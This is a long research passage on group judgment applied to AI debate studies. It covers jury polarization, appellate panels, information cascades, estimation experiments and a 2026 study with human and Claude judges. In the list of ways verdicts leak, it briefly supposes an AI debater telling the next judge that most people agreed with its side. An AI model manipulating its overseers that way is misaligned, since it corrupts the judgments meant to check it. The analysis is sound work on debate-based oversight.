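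Deliberation polarised the juries' scores on the rating scale, making high ratings higher and low ratings lower. When juries awarded dollars, they systematically gave more than the median amount their members had wanted beforehand. In 27% of juries, the award was at least as high as the highest amount any member had named alone.

The researchers attribute this to a rhetorical asymmetry: arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. If so, a jury can end up with a severe award without leaning towards severity at the start. The same could happen in a debate study if one kind of argument, such as an appeal to caution, is easier to make in a discussion among judges. Every panel would move towards the cautious answer, and agreement would rise both within and between panels. A study could detect this bias by comparing each panel's verdict with its members'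 earlier private verdicts, but not by comparing separate panels, which is a way to detect group polarization.

Individual jurors' dollar amounts were already erratic, however, and the amounts juries set after deliberating varied even more. Feigenson, in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of a book on these and related experiments, also lists increases in both the size and the variability of awards among the main findings. He notes that jurors start from shared moral intuitions about how bad the defendant's conduct was, so the inconsistency seems to come mostly from turning outrage into dollars.

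Some of the extra variability may come from the awards being larger. If two juries would have awarded $100,000 and $300,000, and deliberation doubles both amounts, the gap between them grows from $200,000 to $400,000, although one award is still three times the other. Even so, the awards after deliberation were less stable than the median of six private judgments would have been.

### Two explanations

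Psychologists have mostly explained group polarization in two ways. According to persuasive-arguments theory, people change their minds because of the arguments they hear, and members of a like-minded group know more arguments for their side than against it. For example, six people who favour a treaty might each know two arguments for it and one against. If the arguments in favour are all different but everybody knows the same argument against, each person ends the discussion knowing twelve arguments for the treaty and one against. It is then reasonable for them to favour the treaty more strongly, though they would be mistaken to treat what they heard as a fair sample of all the possible arguments.

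According to social comparison theory, people want to compare well with the rest of their group. Someone who considers himself a firm supporter of a treaty may find that others are firmer, and strengthen his position to keep up. For this to happen, he needs to know only the others' positions, not their reasons.

The two explanations are hard to separate in like-minded groups because they lead to the same prediction. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments, with 455 undergraduates in total, in which each group contained two subgroups of similar size on opposite sides of an issue. If people compare themselves with those on their own side, the subgroups should move apart. If they respond to arguments, the subgroups should move closer together, because each should hear many new arguments from the other.

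The gap between the two sides shrank a great deal. The groups as a whole also polarized, as usual, but this shift was small compared with how far the two sides moved towards each other. The result favours the explanation based on arguments, assuming the students did not care about their standing in the whole group. If they did, comparing themselves with the other side could also have drawn them together.

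*Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* maintains that arguments alone explain polarization. It replies to Sanders and Baron, who had argued in 1977 that social comparison gives people the motive to shift and that arguments make the shift easier. In a 1986 review of the experiments, Isenberg concluded that both processes contribute and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. Textbooks still teach both, and Macmillan's *Group Decision Making* cites Isenberg in describing them as theories that have stood the test of time.

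Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) found that people also become more extreme by repeating themselves. They varied how often each member of a group talked about an issue and how often each heard others talk about it. People who expressed their view more often became more extreme, especially in groups whose members picked up and repeated each other's arguments. Such a group can polarise without anyone contributing a new argument.

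An AI debate transcript that contains the best arguments for both answers should weaken polarization if the cause is hearing mostly one side's arguments. It would do little about comparison or repetition, which can continue after everyone has read the same balanced material.

### Judges on three-member courts

The US federal courts of appeals provide a large natural experiment on panels whose members hear both sides. Three judges normally decide each case, and each circuit (a regional division of these courts) assigns judges to panels at random. Sunstein, Ellman and Schkade (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, collected 4,958 published decisions and their 14,874 individual votes. They chose areas of law that divide liberals and conservatives, and used the appointing president's party as a stand-in for each judge's ideology.

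The table gives the share of votes for the liberal side in the areas of law where party predicted votes:

| Liberal votes | With two Republican appointees | With one of each | With two Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Republican appointees | 30% | 35% | 44% |
| By Democratic appointees | 45% | 51% | 63% |

Judges' votes depend about as much on their colleagues as on their own party. Republican appointees who sit with two Democratic appointees vote for the liberal side 44% of the time, about as often as Democratic appointees who sit with two Republican appointees (45%). The gap between the parties is widest when judges sit only with appointees of their own party. Democratic appointees then vote for the liberal side 63% of the time, compared with 30% for Republican appointees.

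Panel decisions vary accordingly. Across all the areas studied, panels of three Republican appointees reached a liberal result 34% of the time, and panels of three Democratic appointees did so 61% of the time. Some of this 27-point difference would arise even if judges ignored their colleagues, because a panel with more liberals has more liberal votes. If Republican and Democratic appointees voted independently at their overall rates of 38% and 51%, majorities would be liberal about 32% and 51% of the time, a difference of 19 points. (This is a rough comparison, since the overall rates already include the influence of colleagues and the areas of law differ.)

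Sex discrimination cases show how little can be learned from agreement within a panel. On panels of three Democratic appointees, 75% of individual votes and 75% of panel decisions favored the person claiming discrimination. If each judge had voted independently, with a 75% chance of siding with the claimant in every case, 84% of decisions would have favored the claimant. On panels of three Republican appointees, both figures were 31%, and independent voting would have led to decisions for the claimant in 23% of cases. The close match between votes and decisions suggests that judges on both kinds of panel usually voted together, partly because the law or the facts were clear in some cases.

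Yet if random assignment gave the two kinds of panel similar cases, they would have reached different results in at least 44% of them, because their rates were 75% and 31%.

This pattern did not hold in every area of law. In criminal appeals, claims that the government had taken private property, and challenges to Congress's power over commerce, a judge's own party made little or no practical difference, and colleagues' party made no detectable difference. Judges in these cases had no strong partisan lean for discussion to amplify. In abortion and death penalty cases, a judge's own party mattered a good deal but colleagues' party did not. Democratic appointees cast pro-choice votes 68% of the time with two Republican colleagues and 73% of the time with two Democratic ones. Sunstein and his coauthors suggest that judges vote their convictions in such cases. Like-minded discussion therefore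 seems to have the most effect when people lean one way but are not fully committed.

Sunstein and colleagues present the results as evidence of group polarization, but they are less direct evidence than the Colorado study's because nobody recorded what judges thought before they conferred. Judges may also go along with a majority because a dissent isn't worth the trouble, or trade their vote for a more moderate opinion, and the researchers could not separate these motives from persuasion. A debate study that collects private final verdicts would remove most of the reason to go along, so its panel effects might be smaller.

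They also raise the possibility that a lone judge from the other party acts as a whistleblower, warning the majority when it is about to depart from existing law. In that case, one-party panels would reach more extreme results partly because they lack a critic, and not only because like-minded judges encourage each other. The pattern may also be specific to its period, since *Panel Composition and Voting on the U.S. Courts of Appeals over Time* finds that the link between judges' votes and their colleagues is fairly recent.

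### Deliberative Polls

Defenders of public deliberation reply that a conversation among like-minded people is a poor test of deliberation. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample of the public receives balanced briefing materials, discusses an issue in small mixed groups with trained moderators, and questions experts who hold different views. Participants fill in private questionnaires before and after, and the groups do not have to reach a decision.

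Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, used 21 of these polls to look for three suspected side effects of discussion. With opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, they defined them as follows:

- homogenization: the standard deviation of opinions within a group falls
- polarization: the group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale
- domination: the group's average moves towards the initial average of its socially advantaged members (men, and people with more education or income)

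If we divide the ratings in the example by ten, Panels A and B each show a polarization of 0.15, since their averages move from 0.45 to 0.30 and from 0.55 to 0.70. Both show a homogenization of 0.10, because their standard deviations fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

Luskin and colleagues reasoned that if social pressure drives discussion, all three effects should be positive on average and occur in well over half of cases. Across 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, they found no strong or regular tendency towards any of the three. Some groups polarised, but others moved towards the middle. A group's average almost always moves a little, so some groups would polarise even if every movement were random.

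The 2,601 cases provide much more evidence than the ten or so groups in Colorado, although the cases are not fully independent because the same groups discussed several issues. They show that discussion does not have to polarise people. The polls differ from the Colorado groups in membership, moderation, briefing materials and other ways, so we cannot tell from this comparison which feature prevents polarisation. The experiments with divided groups of undergraduates suggest that mixed membership matters, since bringing two sides together was enough to narrow the gap between them.

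Luskin and colleagues also explain why polarization is not always a distortion. People who have never thought about an issue often give answers near the middle. After weighing the arguments, they may find that one side suits their values much better and move towards the extreme. Other people start with extreme opinions because they have mostly heard from their own side, and they may move towards the middle once they hear from the other. A shift towards the extreme could therefore come from learning or from group pressure, and telling which requires knowing what people heard.

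Averages can miss some changes of opinion. If five members of a group favour a policy and five oppose it, and two from each side switch, the average and the spread stay the same although four people have changed their minds. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of how opinions change in deliberation, warns that standard measures may overlook complex changes like this. It links opinion change to the selective uptake of well-reasoned arguments, but the association depends on how one defines a good argument. A debate study has to match each judge's verdicts from before and after discussion to show who changed their mind.

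### What an AI debate provides

An AI debate gives every judge arguments for both sides, as a Deliberative Poll does for its participants. Six Boulder liberals who read such a debate about the treaty would know more than one argument against it before they began to talk, so the imbalance in the example, twelve arguments to one, would be less likely. But they might still spend the discussion on the arguments they liked. Each could also discover how firmly the others supported the treaty, and all could become more certain by repeating their reasons.

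Two-sided arguments may not be enough. Appeals court judges hear arguments from lawyers for both parties and have long training in weighing them, yet their votes still vary with who else is on the panel. The debate format does not provide a moderator or a mixed panel, so researchers have to arrange both.

A mixed pool can still produce panels of like-minded judges. If half of a large pool leans each way and a researcher draws panels of three at random, a quarter of the panels will contain only like-minded judges. If 80% of the pool leans one way, about half will. Panels of six would reduce these shares to about 3% and 26%.

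## Judges who see earlier verdicts

Judges on a mixed panel can influence one another without meeting if they decide in turn and each sees the earlier verdicts. A judge who finds a debate close and knows that two colleagues chose the same side has a sensible reason to join them. The next judge then sees three matching verdicts. A run of decisions like this, in which people follow earlier verdicts and disregard their own evidence, is called an information cascade. It requires no discussion and, unlike group polarization, no shared lean at the start.

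Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, explained how earlier verdicts influence later ones. In one of their examples, a paper goes from journal to journal. A referee who knows that another journal rejected it should lean towards rejection, because the first referee may have found a real fault. A third referee who knows of two rejections will lean further.

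### How a cascade starts

In the simplest version of the model, people choose in a fixed order between two options that are equally likely to be right. Each person has private evidence, and its errors are statistically independent of the errors in other people's evidence. Everyone sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Everyone wants to be right, and nobody cares about fitting in.

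A debate judge's private evidence is his or her own reading of the transcript. Suppose that each judge's reading points to the right answer two times in three:

1. Judge 1 has nothing else to go on and follows their own reading.
2. Judge 2 can work out Judge 1's reading from the verdict. If Judge 2's reading agrees with it, the verdicts match. If the readings conflict, they cancel out, and Judge 2 tosses a coin.
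3. Judge 3 sees either a split or a match. A split gives no information, so Judge 3 is in the same position as Judge 1. After a match, Judge 3 joins the first two, whatever their own reading suggests.
4. Judge 4 learns nothing from Judge 3's decision to join, because Judge 3 would have joined with either reading. Judge 4 therefore faces the same choice and also joins, and so does everyone afterwards.

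Whether Judge 3 should join the first two judges when they agree depends on how reliable their agreement is. Both choose the right answer with probability 5/9, which is 4/9 for two correct readings plus 1/9 for a correct reading, then a wrong one, then a coin toss that settles on the first judge's answer. By the same reasoning, both choose the wrong answer with probability 2/9 (1/9 + 1/9). Their shared verdict is therefore 2.5 times as likely to be right as wrong. If Judge 3's own reading contradicts it, that reading gives odds of 2 to 1 against that verdict, which leaves odds of 1.25 to 1 in favour of joining.

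In the remaining 2/9 of cases the first two judges split, and the process starts again with the next two. Each time, the judges are 2.5 times as likely to settle on the right answer as on the wrong one, so the run eventually settles on the right answer with probability 5/7, or about 71%. If readings are right with probability p, the general formula is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

This is hardly better than one judge deciding alone, who is right 67% of the time, and adding more judges to the sequence doesn't help. Cascades also start quickly. In this example, one has started after two judges 78% of the time and after four judges 95% of the time. Even when the private evidence is almost worthless, the chance that ten judges decide without starting a cascade is less than 0.1%.

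### Seven judges apart and seven in turn

Suppose instead that seven judges with the same quality of evidence vote separately. Any two of them agree when both are right (4/9) or both are wrong (1/9), so raw agreement is 5/9, or 56%. The majority is right when at least four of the seven are right, which has a probability of 1,808/2,187, or 83%.

The table compares these judges with seven who vote in turn. It also includes a version in which a judge who faces a tie follows their own reading instead of tossing a coin. In that version, two matching verdicts always reflect two matching readings, which are four times as likely to be right as wrong.

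| Seven judges (arithmetic) | Raw agreement | Majority is right | Majorities of two such panels agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting separately | 56% | 83% | 71% |
| Voting in turn, ties by coin toss | 93% | 71% | 59% |
| Voting in turn, ties by own reading | 83% | 79% | 67% |

The panels with the highest agreement are the least accurate, so a researcher who chose a procedure by agreement alone would pick the wrong one. If the right answers are balanced between the two sides, kappa is about 0.11 for judges who vote separately and 0.85 for those who vote in turn with coin tosses.

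Having a second panel judge the same debate would reveal the problem without anyone knowing the correct answer, as it did for the grant panels that conferred. When judges vote in turn and toss coins, the second panel reaches the same majority verdict as the first only 59% of the time.

Real debate judges would probably lose less accuracy than this. They all read the same transcript, so their errors overlap, and voting separately would improve accuracy less than in the table. If all seven judges read the transcript the same way, voting in turn would not lower accuracy, because no judge would have different evidence to add. A cascade lowers accuracy most in a diverse pool, where each judge might have noticed something different.

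### Why a long run of agreement is weak evidence

Once a cascade has started, further verdicts add no information. If the first two judges agree and 98 more follow them, the 100 verdicts contain no more evidence about the answer than the first two did. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that cascades are fragile, because a small amount of new public evidence, even if weaker than one person's private evidence, can make people rely on their own judgment again.

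In the example, the odds in favour of a unanimous run are only 2.5 to 1. Suppose everyone now learns that the winning debater made a factual error, and that this counts against the run by slightly less than 2 to 1. The odds fall to a little over 1.25 to 1, so the next judge whose own reading favours the other side will vote for it, even though 100 people have voted the other way.

The fragility of runs is useful because a wrong run can end. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often runs are on the right option after 1,000 people when private evidence is right 75% of the time. The share is 81% without public evidence, 86% with an average of one public release of evidence per 1,000 people, and 98% with an average of ten. A wrong run in a debate study with seven judges has little chance of being corrected this way, because the study usually ends before new evidence appears.

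### The urn experiment

Anderson and Holt tested the theory with people in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Urn A held two light balls and one dark ball, and Urn B held one light and two dark. The experimenters chose an urn at random, and six participants took turns to draw a ball, put it back and predict which urn it came from. Everyone heard the predictions, but nobody saw another person's ball. Participants earned money for a correct prediction.

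A ball indicates the right urn two times in three, as in the example with judges. In 56 rounds, the earlier predictions favored one urn strongly enough to make a cascade possible, and a cascade formed in 41 of those rounds (73%). Some cascades settled on the wrong urn, after the first few people happened to draw misleading balls.

The participants knew exactly how good everyone's evidence was, so they could work out fairly easily how much to trust a prediction. Debate judges know much less. A judge might follow earlier verdicts too readily because they think the other judges read the transcript more carefully, or ignore those verdicts because they suspect the others rushed.

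Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the result and added a version in which people had an incentive to match other people's reports. They again observed substantial cascades. Something similar could happen in debate research if judges see each other's verdicts and know that researchers will pay them, or keep them in the pool, for agreeing with the consensus.

### Estimates that converge without improving

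Seeing other people's answers can also raise agreement on questions that don't involve choosing between two options. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people to estimate quantities such as crime rates and the lengths of borders over several rounds, and paid them for accuracy. Between rounds, some people saw the average of the group's estimates, some saw every estimate, and a control group saw neither.

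When people saw others' estimates, their own became less spread out, but the group did not become more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues also report that the truth tended to end up near the edge of the range of estimates, or at least outside the middle, where an outside observer would be less likely to look for it. People also became more confident without having better reason to be.

A small example shows how this can happen. Three people estimate the length of a border that is really 100 km long:

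| | Estimates (km) | Group average | Error of the group average | Average error of one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the average | 80, 130, 150 | 120 | 20 | 33 |
| After seeing the average | 110, 120, 130 | 120 | 20 | 20 |

The estimates now look much more reliable, but their average is as wrong as before, and the truth, which was within their range, is now outside it. Even so, each person's estimate is closer to the truth on average, because moving towards the middle removes individual errors.

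This helps to explain why other researchers have found benefits from the same kind of influence. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports that the median individual error in a game of guessing proportions fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after people saw others' answers, and then to 9.8. Individual errors can fall in this way without the group average becoming more accurate. The difference matters for a debate study that takes the majority verdict, because its result depends on the accuracy of the group.

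Social influence can also make the group more accurate. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) disputes the conclusion of Lorenz and colleagues, and cites earlier work in which receiving statistics or arguments as feedback made estimates more accurate than receiving no feedback. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes the findings as conflicting and, as its title indicates, traces part of the conflict to how the initial estimates are distributed. Influence can help if the people furthest from the truth move the most. The loss of spread is visible in every case, but it is hard to tell without an answer key whether those people moved the most.

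### People often trust their own evidence too much

The cascade model assumes that people weigh earlier choices correctly. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, tested this with data from 13 experiments similar to Anderson and Holt's. He estimated how often a person in each situation would have been right to go against their own evidence, and compared this with what people did. Someone who only wants to be right should switch once the odds against their own evidence pass 1 to 1. The average player switched only when they passed 2 to 1. In situations where following the others was the better choice, most decisions were wrong.

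Suppose that the first two people in the urn experiment predict Urn A, each following their own draw. Their predictions favour Urn A by 4 to 1. A third person who draws a dark ball has evidence of 2 to 1 for Urn B, which reduces the odds for Urn A to 2 to 1. In theory this person should clearly predict Urn A too, but Weizsäcker's average player would be undecided, because that is exactly the threshold of 2 to 1.

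Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a weaker bias. Weizsäcker had estimated from the data how reliable people's private evidence was, although the participants already knew the true figure. Errors in these estimates can make sensible people look stubborn. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true figures and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions:

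| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions when people should have followed others | 44% | 60% |
| Odds at which people switch (calculated from the published probabilities) | 2.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

People still relied too much on their own evidence, but when they should have followed others, they earned 87% of what the best decisions would have paid, compared with 93% when they should have followed their own evidence. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also cite their own experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, in which this bias was nearly absent. The evidence therefore suggests that people are somewhat reluctant to follow others, but how reluctant is uncertain.

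Reluctance to follow others makes a person's own verdict less accurate but helps those who come later, because a verdict that reflects a judge's own reading gives them something to learn from. In the example with judges, suppose ties go to the judge's own reading. If judges start to follow when one side is two verdicts ahead, a long run settles on the right answer 80% of the time. If they wait until one side is three ahead, this rises to 89%. Judges who wait will sometimes vote for the less likely answer, but the run as a whole contains more of the judges' own evidence.

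So real judges would probably produce fewer cascades than the model predicts, and somewhat better ones. They would still produce some, because even a reluctant judge will follow if enough others agree. Anderson and Holt's participants formed cascades in most of the rounds where one was possible.

### Who opens the discussion

If early opinions carry too much weight, who speaks first in a discussion should also matter. Stelmakh and colleagues tested this during the review process of ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference. Their experiment covered 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed, and 2,797 reviewers took part in the discussions. For about half of the papers, chosen at random, the organisers asked the most positive reviewer to open the online discussion and then the most negative one to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order. Reviewers did not know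 about the experiment.

Not everyone followed the organisers' request, but enough did that the two groups differed greatly in who spoke first. The reviewers who opened the discussions had originally given the papers an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 6.

The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% of those in the second. If discussions had followed their openers, the first group should have had the higher rate. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104), and its 95% interval runs from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances in the first group to 1 point more. The requests changed the opener from one extreme to the other for about 44% of the papers. Allowing for this, the result is compatible with a herding effect of at most about 2 points.

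This is good evidence against a strong first-speaker effect, but it is not a test of cascades. In a cascade, people see earlier verdicts before committing to their own. Here, all the reviewers had read the paper and submitted a written review before the discussion. They could also read one another's reviews, so whoever spoke first revealed little that the others could not already see.

Reviewers' scores converged during the discussions. The standard deviation of a paper's scores fell by 0.23 points in the first group and 0.21 in the second, while the average score hardly changed. Reviewers moved towards the middle of the opinions expressed, regardless of who opened the discussion, much as people did in the estimation experiments.

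Older studies found that the first proposal did matter. In one cited by Stelmakh and colleagues, the first solution proposed predicted a group's decision better than the average of its members' earlier private opinions. This doesn't show that speaking first influenced the decision, because the first speaker may have been unusually persuasive or may have noticed which way the group was leaning. The conference trial avoided this problem by choosing the openers' side at random.

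### Cascades, conformity and persuasion

A judge may adopt an earlier judge's verdict for different reasons, which require different remedies. In a cascade, the judge treats the verdict as evidence about the right answer. In conformity, the judge wants to fit in or avoid the discomfort of disagreeing, and may privately think the others are wrong. In persuasion, the judge hears the reasons for the verdict and finds them convincing.

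| | If nobody will see the judge's own verdict | If the judge learns that the earlier judges tossed coins |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Still follows | Stops following |
| Conformity | Has little reason to follow | May still follow |
| Persuasion | Still follows | Still follows, if the reasons are good |

Secret ballots remedy conformity but don't prevent cascades, because a judge who has seen the earlier tally can still treat it as evidence. To prevent a cascade, researchers have to hide the earlier verdicts from each judge until that judge has voted.

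Persuasion is the only one of these processes that lets a later judge check what an earlier one noticed. If Judge 1 reports that a debater misquoted a source, Judge 2 can look it up. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see only earlier choices with people who see the evidence behind them. When the evidence is visible, even a judge who votes with the majority adds to the evidence available to later judges, and enough contrary evidence will eventually reverse a run of wrong verdicts. This is a reason to share findings rather than verdicts, though the earlier studies of grant panels show that exchanging reasons does not guarantee agreement between separate panels.

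Researchers do not always use "conformity" in this sense. *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) found that people who saw others' responses moved towards the group average when they earned money for their own accuracy, which made the group less accurate. When pay depended on the group's performance, opinions became more diverse and the group more accurate. But people who want to be right have good reason to treat the average as evidence, so this may have been closer to a cascade than to an attempt to fit in. Paying each judge for correct verdicts, as many studies do, would not stop this and could encourage it.

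### Where debate studies can leak verdicts

A researcher who never intends to show judges earlier verdicts may do so by accident:

- **Running tallies.** A screen that shows how many judges have chosen each side is enough to start a cascade. In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, the difference between the two counts is as informative as the complete list of earlier choices.
- **Open ballots.** A show of hands, or a round in which judges state their verdicts aloud, lets later judges adjust to earlier ones, as in the grant panels that Pier and colleagues recorded.
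- **A senior judge who speaks first.** Suppose that the senior judge is right 75% of the time and six others are right 67% of the time. Anyone whose reading conflicts with the senior judge's verdict should still follow it, by 3 to 2. The panel is then unanimous and right 75% of the time, while the majority of seven separate votes would be right about 84% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that it may be better for the least accurate people to decide first.
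- **Chatrooms and shared notes.** Judges who use them to ask about the task can also mention how they voted, even if they work on different days.
- **Practice material.** If the researcher takes a worked example from a debate that is part of the study, its verdict and explanation give judges an answer to copy.
- **The debaters themselves.** A debater who knows the earlier verdicts can tell the next judge that most people agreed with its side. The judge might then follow the crowd while appearing to respond to an argument.

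Sometimes only some of the judges may see earlier verdicts. If the first three vote before the tally appears and the rest vote after it, raw agreement for the whole panel mixes independent verdicts with ones the tally may have influenced. If the study records when each judge voted and what was on their screen, researchers can calculate agreement for the first three alone.

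## AI debate judges who vote alone or deliberate

Researchers can see how contact between judges changes their verdicts by recording each judge's verdict before and after it. Debate researchers have rarely been able to do this because most used one judge per debate. Carro and colleagues did it in a 2026 study that put both people and AI models on panels, an arrangement the UK AI Security Institute has suggested for debate.

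The debates covered ten technologies that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. For each technology, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement, and ten matching pairs of specific statements. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false statement paired with that one is that the country funded some research and then changed its priorities. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in a pair over three rounds, without knowing what the judges believed.

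Like Rahman and colleagues, the researchers sorted judges by prior belief. They classed judges who accepted the true general statement as true-belief judges and the rest as false-belief judges. About half the judges fell into each group.

Every question had a known answer (though no outside expert checked the statements), so the researchers measured accuracy and reported very few agreement rates. For most comparisons, readers have to infer agreement from the accuracies or from how often judges switched sides.

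### People who talked after the debate

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people on Prolific and kept 507 after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Each person judged one debate. In one condition, 127 people working alone chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. They then joined small chat rooms for 3 to 10 minutes, where a coordinator posted neutral prompts to keep everyone involved, and gave a third answer in private after the discussion.

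| People's accuracy | Scored by | Before the debate | After the debate | After talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with other people | Person (127) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Talked with two AI models | Person (105) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | Group of three (72) | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | Group of three (72) | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Judges' accuracy was 63% after the debate and did not improve when they talked with other people. Six judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and seven switched the other way. With so few switches, the study could have missed a real improvement of up to about 5 points, but not a large one. Judges' average confidence still rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

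Agreement may well have risen too. Suppose every room held three people, each independently right 63% of the time. About 53% of pairs in the same room would agree before talking. If each of the 13 people who switched was the odd one out in a different room and joined the other two, agreement would rise to about 74%. If they switched in other patterns, agreement might not rise at all, and accuracy would look flat in either case.

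People talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements, without knowing what they were talking to. The small gain after talking was not statistically significant. The models did not persuade each other either. They agreed in 36.0% of rooms before the debate and in 33.7% by the end of the discussion. Carro and colleagues report few other agreement rates directly.

### Why voting seems to help so much more

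The published accuracy gains were 19 points for voting and 10 points, from start to finish, for people who deliberated, but these figures measure different things. Carro and colleagues formed the 72 voting groups afterwards, each from three people who had read the same debate in three of the conditions, including the two with chat rooms. They counted the majority of the answers that each group's members had given privately before any discussion, so nobody took part in an actual vote. Accuracy in the voting rows is therefore the share of groups that were right, while in the other rows it is the share of people.

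A majority vote amplifies voters' lean toward the right or wrong answer. Across the three conditions combined, 48.5% of people were right before the debate and 58.6% after it. If people in groups of three made independent errors, the majority would be right about 48% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. Taking a majority vote would therefore increase the gain from 10 points to 15. The real groups started lower, at 43.1%, but chance could explain that difference with 72 groups.

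The final accuracies are a better guide, and they are nearly identical at 62.5% and 62.2%. This comparison still slightly favors discussion, because the people in the chat rooms were already better judges than the average person in the voting pool. Three independent judges who are each right 63% of the time would produce a correct majority about 69% of the time. The cleanest test would compare majority votes within each chat room before and after discussion. The evidence so far suggests that voting is at least as good as discussion and much cheaper, but the study doesn't show that it is 9 points better.

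Weighting votes by confidence gave the best human result, though the difference from an ordinary vote was only two groups out of 72. Weighting may help because 74% of the human judges who reported a confidence of at least 75 were right, compared with 61% of all human judges.

A group's makeup mattered more than how the researchers combined its votes. The debate raised accuracy from 67% to 83% in groups with a true-belief majority. It also raised accuracy from 19% to 42% in groups with a false-belief majority, but most of these groups still reached the wrong verdict.

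### When small groups do improve on a crowd

Carro and colleagues modelled their chat rooms on an experiment in which discussion had worked very well. Navajas, Niella and colleagues ran that experiment with 5,180 audience members at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires (*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, 2017). Each person first answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions and had one minute to agree on a joint answer to each, which a silent moderator wrote down. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

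Only 280 groups, totaling 1,400 people, handed in complete answers. The average of four groups' joint answers had about half the error of the average of all 1,400 initial answers. A second attempt alone doesn't explain this, because averages improved by less than 3% on the questions that nobody discussed. Navajas and colleagues later repeated the procedure with 100 students, and the average of four groups' joint answers was again more accurate than the average of everyone's initial answers. The students mostly said that they had shared arguments and reasoned together.

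As in the grant panels, discussion made people's judgments more similar within each group but less similar between groups. But in Buenos Aires the crowd as a whole became more accurate, so divergence between panels does not always mean that discussion failed.

Both things can happen because an average has two sources of error. One is bias, the amount by which estimates are wrong on average, and the other is the variation between them, which shrinks as more estimates go into the average. For m independent estimates, the expected squared error of their average is

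bias² + variance / m

Suppose that a crowd's estimates of a tower's height are 30 metres too low on average. With 1,400 people the variation hardly matters, and the crowd is off by about 30 metres. Now suppose that groups' joint answers are only 10 metres too low on average but vary a lot from group to group, with a standard deviation of 40 metres. One group's answer is typically off by 41 metres (the square root of 100 + 1,600), which is worse than the crowd. The average of four groups is typically off by 22 metres (the square root of 100 + 400), which is better. Discussion reduced the bias, and averaging over separate groups removed much of the variation that discussion had added. (The numbers are invented, but Navajas and colleagues did find that joint answers were less biased than the average of the members' initial answers.)

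The two experiments scored answers differently, which helps to reconcile their results. In Buenos Aires, one group's joint answer was no more accurate than the average of five people who had not talked, and discussion had an advantage only when the researchers averaged the answers of three or more groups. The chat-room study scored people individually and never combined rooms, so it could not have found that kind of advantage.

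Averaging the revised answers of people from different discussion groups gave 26% less error than averaging those of the same number of people who had talked to one another. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was also more accurate than the average of the entire audience's answers before discussion.

Discussion may help less after an AI debate than it did in Buenos Aires. The people there had heard no arguments before their discussion, whereas debate judges have already read the case for each side. Averaging numerical estimates can also cancel errors, as when one group guesses too high and another too low, but when judges choose between two statements, only their votes can be averaged. Combining the verdicts of several panels would still help, but only if most panels tend to be right.

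### Judges who agree because they hold the same belief

In the 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge model, was right 85% of the time before it read a debate. To create disagreement, Carro and colleagues wrote either the true or the false general statement into each model's instructions as its prior belief.

After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it had the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had the false one. Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose in both groups, from 61.7% to 70.2% for those with the true belief and from 20.0% to 44.4% for those with the false one.

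These accuracies give the following agreement rates, on the assumption that judges' errors are independent:

| Implied agreement (arithmetic) | Two true-belief judges | Two false-belief judges | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| People before the debate | 53% | 68% | 43% |
| People after the debate | 58% | 51% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 before the debate | 84% | 77% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 after the debate | 88% | 85% | 14% |

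As with Rahman and colleagues' judges, the figures for two judges with the same belief are minimums for a large pool. The figures for two judges with different beliefs assume that their errors are unrelated across questions. Without that assumption, agreement for the model after a debate could be only slightly higher, because judges with accuracies of 93.4% and 8.1% can't agree on more than about 15% of questions.

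A researcher who recruited only false-belief models as judges would see at least 85% agreement. If the right answers were balanced between the two sides, kappa would be about 0.70, which many researchers would accept as good reliability, yet the judges would be wrong about 92% of the time. A majority vote of seven independent judges of this kind would be right in only about 0.1% of debates. Agreement rose from 77% to 85% during the debate, while accuracy fell.

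Among people with a false belief, agreement fell from 68% to 51% because the debate corrected some of them. Most had started with the same mistake, so those who changed their minds now disagreed with those who had not. Someone who judged the debates by agreement alone would conclude that they had confused people. In a pool split evenly between people with and without a false belief, agreement would be about 51% both before and after the debate, even though the share who were right rose from 41% to 58%.

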